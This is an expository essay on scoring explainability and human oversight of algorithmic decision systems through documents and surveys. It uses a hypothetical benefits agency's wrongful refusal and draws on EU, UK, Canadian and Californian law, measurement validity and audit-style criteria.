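# Measuring explainability and human oversight in algorithmic decision systems through documentation and surveys

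## What is measured, and what documents and surveys can observe

Public bodies and companies use algorithmic decision systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a visa or a job. Such a system consists of software that makes, recommends or ranks decisions about people, together with the staff and procedures around it. Laws and internal policies commonly call for explainability and human oversight from the organisations that run these systems. Explainability is how well an organisation can tell a given audience how the system works or why it produced a particular decision, and how well that audience can understand the explanation. Human oversight is the arrangements through which people monitor the system, judge its outputs and can change or stop them.

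Most checks on whether organisations meet these expectations are either documentation reviews or surveys. In a documentation review, assessors score written records about the system against fixed criteria. In a survey, staff or the people affected answer a fixed set of questions with set answer scales (a survey instrument). Both methods cost less than observing the system in use, but neither observes the decisions directly.

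### A benefits agency

A hypothetical agency pays monthly income support to claimants, who declare their earnings. Its software compares each declaration with employers' payroll records, computes a score, and flags for refusal any claim that scores above a threshold. A caseworker sees the flag with a few short reasons and confirms or rejects it. The agency sends no refusal until he confirms the flag. His target is 90 flags a day, which leaves about five minutes for each. Refused claimants get a letter and can appeal.

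One of the fictional agency's flags today is wrong. It concerns a cleaner who earns £1,000 a month and whose employer paid her on 30 March and again on 29 April. The software counts income over a rolling month, so it recorded her monthly income as £2,000. Human Rights Watch reported the same error in Universal Credit, a British benefits system, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses it to show how an untested assumption about pay dates can deprive people of money they need.

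*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines the system broadly, including software that only supplies information for a human decision and covering the whole process from procurement to the consequences of a decision and any later audit. By that definition, the agency's system includes the daily target, the staff manual, the letter template and the supplier's contract. A system also need not involve machine learning. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), counts fixed rules and programmed logic as well as AI. The wide definition matters for measurement because problems often start outside the model, and an assessor who examines only the scoring model will miss the target of 90 a day.

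### Explaining the system and explaining a decision

*What goes into an explanation?*, a page by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governed its system, from outcome-based ones, which cover what happened in a particular case. The page is part of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance that the ICO produced with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025, so details may change, but the distinction is likely to stay useful.

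At the agency, a process-based explanation might be a web page on which records the software matches, how the agency tested it and who is responsible for it. An outcome-based explanation would tell the cleaner that the agency counted £2,000 of pay between 30 March and 29 April, so she could quickly spot the mistake, which even a thorough web page would not help her find. An agency can therefore document its system very well while explaining almost nothing about its decisions, and a checklist that adds the two together will hide this difference.

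Whether an explanation is good also depends on who receives it. The ICO names three audiences: people affected by a decision, staff whose decisions the system supports, and auditors or other external reviewers. The cleaner needs the disputed figure, in plain words, and a way to contest it. The caseworker benefits from knowing when flags tend to be wrong, for instance when two paydays fall close together. An auditor will want test results, software versions and records from many cases, most of which would make the disputed figure harder for the cleaner to find. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or the wrong kind, can leave a process more opaque than before.

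An explanation that is easy to understand does not necessarily help its reader. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in written vignettes. Some vignettes included a recommendation from software. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A survey of how clear they found the explanation might not have detected this effect.

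### Reviewing a case, monitoring the system, hearing an appeal

"Human oversight" is just as loose a term. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it in terms of monitoring and intervening, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. People at the agency could monitor and intervene at several points.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would call the caseworker who reviews each case a gate, since the process cannot produce a refusal without him. If refusals instead went out automatically after five days unless he stopped them, he would be a switch, able to redirect the process but not needed for it to run. Baum and Laux reserve the term oversight for people in this second position who are also prepared and able to step in. Everyday usage also includes the gate, but their main point still holds, because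 a caseworker who clicks "confirm" on everything is not overseeing the refusals even though each one requires him.

Monitoring covers many cases at once. A team leader who reads weekly figures might notice that flags cluster among people whose paydays fall near the end of a month, and get the counting window changed. That would protect future claimants, but it wouldn't help the cleaner if her refusal has already gone out.

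An appeal reopens a single decision after it has taken effect, and only if the person affected asks. The ICO advises organisations to tell people whom to contact, how long a review will take and what the reviewer will consider. Counting appeals is a poor test of whether this works because, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) explains, people may not know the procedure exists or may fear the consequences of using it. The paper recommends checking, among other things, whether someone other than the original decision-maker really re-examines the case.

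An agency with any of these arrangements can truthfully answer "yes" to the question "Do humans review automated decisions?", so the answer is nearly useless unless we know which arrangement the respondent had in mind.

### Constructs and indicators

Nobody can observe effective oversight directly. Social scientists call a property of this sort a construct, and the observable things they take as evidence of it indicators. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) illustrates the terms with temperature, defined as the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a substance, and two thermometers. The reading on one of them is

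x₁ = w₁τ + ε₁

where τ is the true temperature, w₁ is how strongly the reading responds to it, and ε₁ is error. The other thermometer has its own weight and its own error.

The same equation applies to the agency, with τ as the effectiveness of the caseworkers' review. One indicator might be the agency's score on a document checklist, and another might be the caseworkers' average agreement with "I have enough time to check each flag". When w is close to zero, the indicator hardly changes with τ. The existence of a manual is probably such an indicator, because agencies will have one whether their review is good or bad.

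The error term should be questioned more than it usually is, because taking more readings averages errors away only if they scatter evenly around zero. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Caseworkers who answer their employer's questionnaire about how carefully they work may well err mostly in one direction too. If they do, asking 500 of them instead of 50 would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

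Before choosing indicators, someone has to spell out the construct. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold, while granting that other accounts are possible:

- causal power: does rejecting the flag actually stop the refusal?
- epistemic access: can the caseworker see the two pay dates, or only the £2,000 total?
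- self-control: can he still concentrate, and act on his own judgement, at the ninetieth flag?
- fitting intentions: is he trying to catch wrong refusals, or to hit his target?

A checklist can cover the first two fairly well but will cover the others poorly. An assessment can measure conditions, as in this list, or results, as in Gaube and colleagues' definition. Conditions are easier to document, but an agency could appear to satisfy all four and still refuse the cleaner, which would mean that either an indicator was poor or the list was incomplete.

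### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person applies it. The software's income measure is unreliable because starting the rolling month a few days later cuts the cleaner's measured income from £2,000 to £1,000, though her pay has not changed. Measures of oversight can be unreliable too. If one auditor reads the agency's manual and gives "reviewers have adequate authority" full marks while another gives it none, the score depends on the auditor. Agreement statistics measure the extent of this problem. A highly reliable measure may still reveal little about oversight. For example, both auditors will agree perfectly on whether the manual names a reviewer, but a name does not show that the reviewer has adequate authority.

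Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree, and they distinguish seven aspects of it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarizes each aspect in a line. Four of them matter most for checklists and questionnaires.

Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers everything relevant in the construct. A checklist that covers authority and training but not time leaves out the part of the construct where the agency's problem lies.

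Convergent validity is a measure's agreement with other validated measures of the same construct. Two checklists that both count policy documents will give similar scores, but this is weak evidence of validity if neither has been shown to be linked to oversight.

A measure lacks discriminant validity when it captures something other than what it is meant to measure. If checklist scores rise with the size of an agency's legal department, regardless of what its caseworkers do, they probably measure skill at drafting documents.

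Criterion validity, which Jacobs and Wallach treat as predictive validity, is whether scores agree with relevant facts outside the measure. If the checklist works, caseworkers at agencies that score high on it should catch more seeded errors, which are wrong flags that a tester has placed among their cases without affecting anyone.

A failure of this kind can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Jacobs and Wallach discuss American health-care software that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. Researchers examined one such model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected for extra help were Black.

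### Written, reported and observed evidence

Documents show what somebody wrote down and surveys show what people believe or are willing to say, but neither directly shows what happened to the cleaner's claim. An assessor needs observed evidence for that: case files, system logs, reviewers at work, or tests with known answers.

| Question about the agency | Written evidence | Reported evidence | Observed evidence |
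|---|---|---|---|
| Can the caseworker reject a flag? | A manual that grants him the authority | His belief that managers accept rejections | Rejected flags in the log, and whether payment followed |
| Does he check the income figure? | A procedure that requires the check | His estimate of how often he does it | Whether he opens the payslips and catches a seeded error |
| Does the cleaner understand the refusal? | The text of the letter | Her rating of its clarity | Whether she can find the doubtful £2,000 and contest it |

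Documents and surveys can give very different pictures of the same system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. According to the EDPS, advisers had formal authority to override the category, and a documentation review would have found this. But they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and in some offices local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An anonymous survey of advisers could have picked up much of this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, staff were formally responsible for validating debt notices, but investigations found that many processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

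Cobbe and colleagues conclude that organisations must record what actually occurs, because workflows on paper tend to differ from daily practice. Documents can also omit things that staff do routinely but never thought to write down, so a missing record is only weak evidence that a practice doesn't exist. Surveys are limited because, as the EDPS notes, people do not always know that an automated system has dealt with them. A claimant who has never heard of the flag cannot say whether anyone explained it.

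Logs don't fit neatly into one column. They are written records, but the software creates them during the work, so they are much closer to events than a manual is. Even so, a log entry can show that the caseworker confirmed the cleaner's flag after eleven seconds, but not what he looked at in that time. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* similarly argues that a high override rate (the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change) is not necessarily good, and that someone has to read the cases behind it.

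### Who measures, and for what

The right mix of evidence depends on who needs it. A regulator supervising several hundred agencies needs criteria that are easy to apply and that different scorers interpret the same way, so it will tend to prefer checklists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of likely checklist items, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether a stop button exists. An assessor can tick both at an agency where nobody ever catches an error. They also describe a test in which overseers monitor a system for a set period and the assessor records whether they detect and correct faulty outputs. This gives direct evidence, but it takes specialist skills, the results may not apply in other settings, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after software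 updates or staff changes. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by testing where a checklist leaves doubt. That seems sensible, but testing only in those cases would miss agencies where the checklist gives a clear but wrong "yes".

An auditor usually has one system to judge and can examine it in detail, provided the records exist and the supplier will release them. An agency buying software has no decisions of its own to inspect before installation, so it relies on the supplier's documents and whatever inspection rights it can write into the contract. Those rights still matter after installation. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property rights.

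Researchers comparing agencies care most about whether a score means the same thing in each one, and they may get franker answers because they impose no penalties. An agency that wants to repair its own process hardly needs a score. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing who monitors what, who may intervene and how. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other, which a total out of 100 would not have revealed.

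Purpose also affects how long a measure stays useful. Once a fine or a contract depends on the checklist, the benefits agency has a strong incentive to write its manual to match the criteria, and it can do so without giving the caseworker more time for each flag. Such consequences of using a measure are one of the seven aspects of validity.

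## Turning legal standards into criteria that can be scored

An assessor scoring the benefits agency usually takes the criteria from the law. But legislators use words such as "meaningful", "solely" and "appropriate" and leave courts to interpret them case by case, while an assessor has to know what to look for and how much of it is enough. Laws also apply under different conditions, so the agency could owe the cleaner an explanation under one law and nothing under another.

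### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses automated decisions mainly in two articles. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least for decisions that fall under Article 22.

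Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The agency cannot send the cleaner's refusal without the caseworker's click, so it might claim that the article does not apply. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, cites joint European guidelines that reject this argument: an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", and a token gesture does not count. Whether the article applies therefore depends on the quality of the caseworker's review. If his review is meaningful, the cleaner may also lose her claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

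In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores lenders use, had argued that the lenders make the decisions. An assessor could turn the Court's test into an indicator by measuring how often the caseworkers' decisions match the flags, but the figure would be ambiguous, because careful caseworkers would also confirm 97% of flags if 97% were right.

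*Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the person must be told, concisely and intelligibly, which procedure and principles were actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every computing step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests. For the cleaner, a sufficient explanation might be that the software would not have flagged her claim had it recorded £1,000 instead of £2,000.

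The Dutch authority's draft guidelines of April 2026 describe such explanations in more detail. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), they separate a general explanation, which organisations should always offer unprompted, from a specific one, which they should make available on request. The specific explanation covers the personal data used, the weight of each factor in the decision, and intermediate steps such as scores. The draft also cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words like "may" and "possibly" are too unclear. Several of these points are easy to score, but the assessor must first decide which document to score. The agency's refusal letter could omit the specific explanation and still follow the draft if the agency supplies one when the cleaner asks.

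Flagging a claim for closer attention is less serious than refusing it. A written answer in the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, reports the Dutch authority's view that public bodies may select cases automatically without a specific legal basis, but only if the selection just determines whether to make enquiries or take similar steps, and any consequences for the person follow meaningful human intervention. The agency's flag recommends a refusal, so the agency would find it hard to rely on this view unless its caseworkers actually investigate.

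### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The Act would probably not cover the agency's software if that software only applies rules written by people, because the Act's definition of AI excludes such systems. The GDPR has no such exception.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it ("deployers") to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its limits. Article 26(2) requires deployers to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be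 able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- (b) stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, known as automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar

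Sterz and colleagues call this a loose collection of items at very different levels of abstraction, ranging from a concrete stop button to an understanding of the system's limits, which could be interpreted in many ways. They also point out that the list never mentions the system's input. This is a serious gap in the cleaner's case, because a caseworker could correctly interpret the output to mean that recorded income exceeds the limit and still miss that the software counted two paydays in one month.

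Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the article does not contain the word "solely", the agency could not avoid this duty by arguing that its caseworker was involved in the decision.

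The high-risk duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An assessor who scores an agency against Article 14 before the relevant date is measuring readiness and should not report a low score as a breach.

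### The UK, Canada and California

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. European regulators had already used the word "meaningful" in guidance. The Act puts it into statute but does not define it, though ministers can add detail by regulation. The Act permits more automated decisions than the EU rule does, but people affected by a significant one must still receive information about it and be able to comment, obtain human intervention and contest it.

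Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, uses a questionnaire to sort systems into four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The published questionnaire results have become a main source for document reviews. The directive also requires a "meaningful explanation" of decisions. Its third review found this phrase unclear, so amendments in 2023 listed what an explanation should include: the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria applied to the data, the output and how to interpret it, and a justification that includes the principal factors. The list makes scoring much easier, but some items would help the cleaner more than others. The agency could cover the system's role and the sources of data with a standard paragraph in every letter, whereas only the criteria, output and justification would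 lead her to the disputed £2,000.

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, applies to employers from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids them to rely solely on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. If they rely on it "primarily", they must direct a human to corroborate the decision, and they may not use an output that the human cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a separate notice in plain language, and the employee can request a description of their own data that the system used. If someone shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The text does not define "primarily", so employers and regulators will probably argue about its meaning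 first.

The notice includes a statement that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. An employer can put this statement in a template, so an assessor who reads only notices would record human review in every case, even where none took place.

### What effective oversight consists of

These laws specify who should oversee a system and some of what they must be able to do, but leave "effective" and "meaningful" largely undefined. The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions) fill part of this gap, and their definitions settle some borderline cases. A stop button that does not work gives an overseer only a pseudo-option, as does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections by default. Epistemic access can be incomplete, but the overseer must know an action that would reduce the risk.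 A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders can take away an overseer's self-control. Someone who wants to do harm can meet the other three conditions and still be an ineffective overseer.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, organisations that blame the reviewer when something goes wrong may be blaming someone who was not responsible. If the caseworker could not see the pay dates and had no practical way to find them out, he lacked epistemic access and so was not responsible for the cleaner's refusal.

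The Dutch guidance starts from the organisation. The March 2025 draft groups its components under human, technology and design, process, and governance, with questions for each. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published the final guidance in July 2025, and the accompanying press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), lists the same areas. The EDPS report of September 2025 starts from how oversight fails, describing twelve assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be wrong. The following table matches the three accounts with the AI Act. The matches for the Act come from Sterz and colleagues, and the others are approximate.

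| Condition | AI Act | Dutch components | Assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Art. 14(4)(d) and (e); authority in Art. 26(2) | Authority, timing | Operators have the authority to decide, and suitable means to override |
| Epistemic access | Art. 14(4)(a), (b) and (c); competence and training in Art. 26(2) | All relevant factors, competence, interface, and the amount, context and order of data | Explainable AI improves oversight; operators know what to do |
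| Self-control | Art. 14(4)(b), (d) and (e) | Workload, routine, support | Automation does not influence judgement; operators are able to do the task |
| Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent | Human discretion, in part | Operators have fitting intentions |

The bottom row is nearly empty on the legal side because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, the Act regulates conduct and mostly does not address motives. A scorer can still look for circumstances that distort motives, such as the role conflict they describe, in which a recruiter has to guard against unfairness while inviting only the candidates who look best. The Dutch draft describes an insurance intermediary that instructs its assessors not to decide for policyholders too often. Such an instruction is a document that a reviewer can request.

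Some material does not fit into the table. The four conditions describe a person, so they do not cover the Dutch governance components, such as whether the organisation tests its process and changes it after feedback. They also omit the assumption that software will hand unusual cases to a human. The EDPS warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody has built in a way to refer the case. At the benefits agency, this would mean asking whether the software refers claims with two paydays in one window or flags them like any other. A checklist derived only from the four conditions would leave out that question, although the answer might have prevented the refusal of the cleaner's claim.

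The EDPS also suggests that, where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were autonomous and apply effective oversight. Its example is a British police force's tool for predicting reoffending, where officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score. The EDPS says its report is not a legal interpretation, but the presumption is close to the reasoning in *SCHUFA* and gives assessors a sensible default when the evidence on reliance is mixed.

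### Working one duty through

Deriving a criterion takes several steps, and writing each one down helps others see where they disagree. This example uses the duty in point (d) of Article 14(4), read together with the requirement of authority in Article 26(2), and treats both as if they already applied to the benefits agency.

Under the legal standard, the overseer must be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

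**Construct.** For the agency, this becomes the degree to which a caseworker who judges a flag to be wrong can stop the refusal it would cause. The definition leaves out whether the caseworker would notice the error, which belongs under points (a) and (c), because an agency where nobody notices errors needs different fixes from one where people notice them and keep quiet.

**Sub-dimensions.** At least four things could stop him. He may lack permission, perhaps only for certain types of claim, although the law covers "any particular situation". The mechanism may fail, so that the refusal goes out anyway. Rejecting a flag may take much longer than confirming it. Finally, he may suffer for rejecting it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a handbook for Polish employment advisers which stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who warned them that the ministry would check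 and they would have to explain themselves. The advisers seldom went against the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues likewise expect overseers to override less often if they must file a report each time, though accountability can also make people more attentive.

Each sub-dimension needs an indicator at each of three levels, taken from the international standards for financial audits (ISA 315 and ISA 330). Auditors use these levels to assess a control, meaning a procedure that should prevent or catch errors. Design is whether the control could work as designed, implementation is whether the organisation has put it into use, and operating effectiveness is whether it worked consistently over the period under review.

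| Sub-dimension | Design | Implementation | Operating effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The manual lets caseworkers reject any flag without a manager's approval | Caseworkers in each office know this and can show how they would do it | Over six months, rejections occur in every office and for every type of claim, or the agency can explain why not |
| Mechanism | The specification makes a rejection cancel the refusal | A trial rejection cancels the refusal | In a sample of rejected flags, no refusal went out |
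| Time | The daily target allows for the extra work of a rejection | Managers apply that allowance | Rejections do not fall on days when caseworkers are behind target |
| Consequences | Policy protects caseworkers who reject a flag in good faith | Training and appraisal forms follow the policy | Caseworkers who reject more flags do not get worse appraisals for it |

**Evidence required.** An assessor can score most of the design column from documents. The implementation column needs a walk-through, in which the assessor follows a case from the flag to the payment, and the last column needs logs and personnel data from the whole period. The auditing standards do not accept questions to staff as sufficient evidence on their own, so a staff survey alone would not meet them. They also allow less testing of automated controls, because software processes each transaction in the same way. One successful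 trial may therefore be enough for the automated mechanism, but it is weak evidence of how caseworkers behave at the end of a busy day.

A simple scale gives a score of 0 if the design is missing or could not work, 1 if it could work but nothing shows that the agency uses it, 2 if a walk-through shows it in use, and 3 if a sample shows that it worked throughout the period. An assessor should accept an unwritten rule if caseworkers describe it consistently and records confirm what they say.

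Suppose the agency's mechanism works every time (3). Caseworkers have permission to reject flags, but one office has had no rejections in six months and nobody can say why (2). The agency has a policy on consequences, but there is no sign that anyone applies it (1). The form for rejecting a flag takes fifteen minutes, which the target of 90 flags a day doesn't allow for, so each rejection takes up the time for three flags (0). The agency scores 6 out of 12. An agency with two 1s and two 2s would get the same total, but its caseworkers would not be penalized by their target for rejecting flags. The assessor should therefore publish the four scores as well as their sum.

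The thresholds are still judgements, since Article 14 does not mention six months and another assessor might accept three. None of these indicators can show that caseworkers reject the right flags. The Dutch draft treats the rejection rate as a starting point for further investigation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists override rates among the metrics in the final guidance. The draft also proposes testing assessors with seeded errors, which it calls mystery shopping. It warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question the algorithm, so using an indicator in the last column could weaken the oversight it is meant to measure.

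### How criteria lose content

Shortcuts in this derivation tend to remove the same kind of content. Suppose the agency's policy team reads point (d) and writes "a reviewer can override the system". This drops "in any particular situation", so the criterion no longer addresses whether reviewers are barred from overriding decisions on some claims. A consultant scoring forty agencies then needs something visible, so the criterion becomes "the interface has an override function", and the supplier answers it with a screenshot. The criterion now covers only the design of the mechanism, which is one of the table's twelve cells. An agency that disciplines every caseworker who uses the override would pass.

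Even careful authors lose content when they restate conditions. In its recommendations, the EDPS restates the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. It turns causal power into a requirement that the system should provide means to intervene and override, which a button could satisfy. It defines self-control as the operator's ability to override when appropriate, which leaves out attention and exhaustion and largely repeats causal power. The report discusses overload and distraction elsewhere, but a checklist copied only from the four bullet points would have two criteria about overriding and none about whether a caseworker is still attentive at the ninetieth flag.

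SB 947 shows the same process in a legislature. In June 2026, the bill required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" whenever an employer relied primarily on the system, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The enacted version requires corroboration, and the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. The committee's analysis mentions cameras in delivery vans that wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. An independent investigation would presumably include asking the driver what had happened, but under the enacted version a reviewer could argue that finding the braking event in the camera's log corroborates the output.

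Other parts of the bill also shrank. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that a right to a copy of twelve months of data became a right to a description of the data. They also show that "worker" became "employee" and that "deactivation" was dropped from the main duties. The June version had expressly covered independent contractors. The enacted section on the burden of proof still mentions "deactivation" once, but the duties it refers to now mention only discipline and termination. Scorers who work from a summary of an earlier version would test employers against duties that no longer exist, so every criterion should record the bill version and section it comes from.

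A quick way to check whether the finished criteria have lost some of the legal standard's content is to ask someone who did not write them to describe an organisation that meets every criterion but defeats the purpose of the law. If they can do this within five minutes, the criteria need more work. The criterion "the interface has an override function" would fail this check almost immediately.

### Precise checklists or open standards

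A precise criterion makes scores easier to compare and lets the agency know in advance what it has to do. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are preferable where the same situation comes up often. This favors rules for benefits decisions, which are very frequent. Sterz and colleagues defend some vagueness but concede that the open wording of Article 14 creates legal uncertainty. Technical standards should reduce that uncertainty, but following them only creates a presumption of compliance, and a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was effective.

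The case for open standards is that oversight depends too much on context for a fixed list. Sterz and colleagues call the vagueness of their definition an essential feature, because the same oversight may be sufficient for one system and useless for another. A factory robot might need a stop button, while someone overseeing a university admissions tool may need only to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens states that its guidance is not a checklist and declines to name an ideal review time. Five minutes per flag would be more than enough to review a misplaced comma but far too little for a disputed employment history. The Dutch draft also warns of tunnel vision, since a long list of questions about human intervention can distract people from asking whether the decision is ethical. Precise criteria also let an organisation work out the least it can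 do to comply.

The two sides are partly arguing about different levels of the derivation. The construct can stay open, as in Canada's "meaningful explanation", while the indicators beneath it are precise, as in the list that Canada later added. The two can conflict, for instance when a letter covers every listed item but the cleaner still cannot find her mistake in it. An assessor should then be able to lower the score and give a written reason, with a second assessor checking a sample of such changes. Scorers will agree somewhat less, but otherwise a letter that has clearly failed would get full marks. Precise indicators deserve more weight when the score is used for a fine or a contract, because the agency is then entitled to know the rules in advance.

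## Scoring documents step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to score forty benefits agencies, including the cleaner's, on how well they oversee their software. It has its criteria and two coders, who will read the documents and assign the scores. Most of the work below is writing decisions down before the coders start reading. Otherwise, nobody else could reproduce the result, and coders who had already seen the documents would be tempted to pick whichever rule gives a plausible score.

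### Choosing the systems

The regulator first defines the population, meaning all the systems the scores should describe. It can use the test in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), a template for publishing information about public-sector algorithms. A tool is in scope if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. Scope depends more on context than on technology. For example, software that turns images into text is out of scope in an archive, but may be in scope if an agency uses it to read handwritten application forms.

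A public register of algorithms is convenient to sample from, but officials choose what goes into it. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes earlier research that found the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers mostly covered uncontentious uses and left out welfare fraud detection. A regulator that sampled from such a register would miss the systems it has most reason to worry about. It is safer to start from a list of agencies and ask each one which software affects its benefit decisions. This takes longer, but the sample then includes agencies that have registered nothing.

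The regulator also has to decide what counts as one case. Das and Guha (2026) collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. Some records described a system and others a use case, and the same system could appear in several sources, so they labelled each record with its source, original identifier and type. For oversight, the best unit is probably one kind of decision at one agency. Ten agencies that buy the same software would then count as ten cases, because their caseworkers have different targets and managers.

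### Collecting the documents

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process reviewable if the records kept about it let others assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They divide the process into four stages. The regulator can use these stages to draw up its list of documents. Some of the placements below are approximate.

| Stage | Documents to seek | What they might reveal in the cleaner's case |
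|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Impact assessment, supplier contract | Whether anyone foresaw two paydays in one month |
| Model building | Test reports, instructions for use | Whether the tests included irregular pay dates |
| Decision-making | Review procedure, training records, logs, notices and decision letters | What the caseworker had to check, and what the cleaner learned |
| Investigation | Audit reports, appeal records, register entry | Whether earlier appeals had exposed the same error |

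Agencies should not respond by recording everything. Cobbe and colleagues propose that useful information should be accurate, relevant and comprehensible to the people who will hold the organisation to account, and proportionate to the transparency those people need. Indiscriminate recording also endangers claimants' privacy. But incomplete records can mislead reviewers about where a problem lies. If the agency logs only the caseworker's clicks, a quick confirmation looks like carelessness even when his screen showed only the £2,000 total.

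The regulator can score only public documents, or request others as well. Anyone can repeat a review of public documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used only public sources to score AI developers' documentation, on the grounds that transparency depends on what outsiders can find and verify. But few agencies publish training records or logs, so a public-only score measures disclosure more than oversight. Requests produce more material, though some agencies won't reply and others will tidy up their files first. Asking for documents dated before the request makes tidying harder. A regulator with the power to demand documents should probably use both kinds of document and report two scores.

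Coders also need to know how each type of document is produced. The UK guidance suggests about 150 words for the part of a register entry on the decision process and its oversight, so an entry may omit caseworkers' workload only because the suggested length is short. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes the UK entries as self-declared, with no review or verification.

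### Fixing the search rule and the cut-off date

A search rule sets out where coders look, which words they search for and when they may stop. Das and Guha combined each country's name with terms such as "AI register" and "algorithm register", searched between 26 June and 11 July 2026, and published their rules for including a source. Without such a rule, coders may search longer for a missing document, such as a training manual, when they like the agency.

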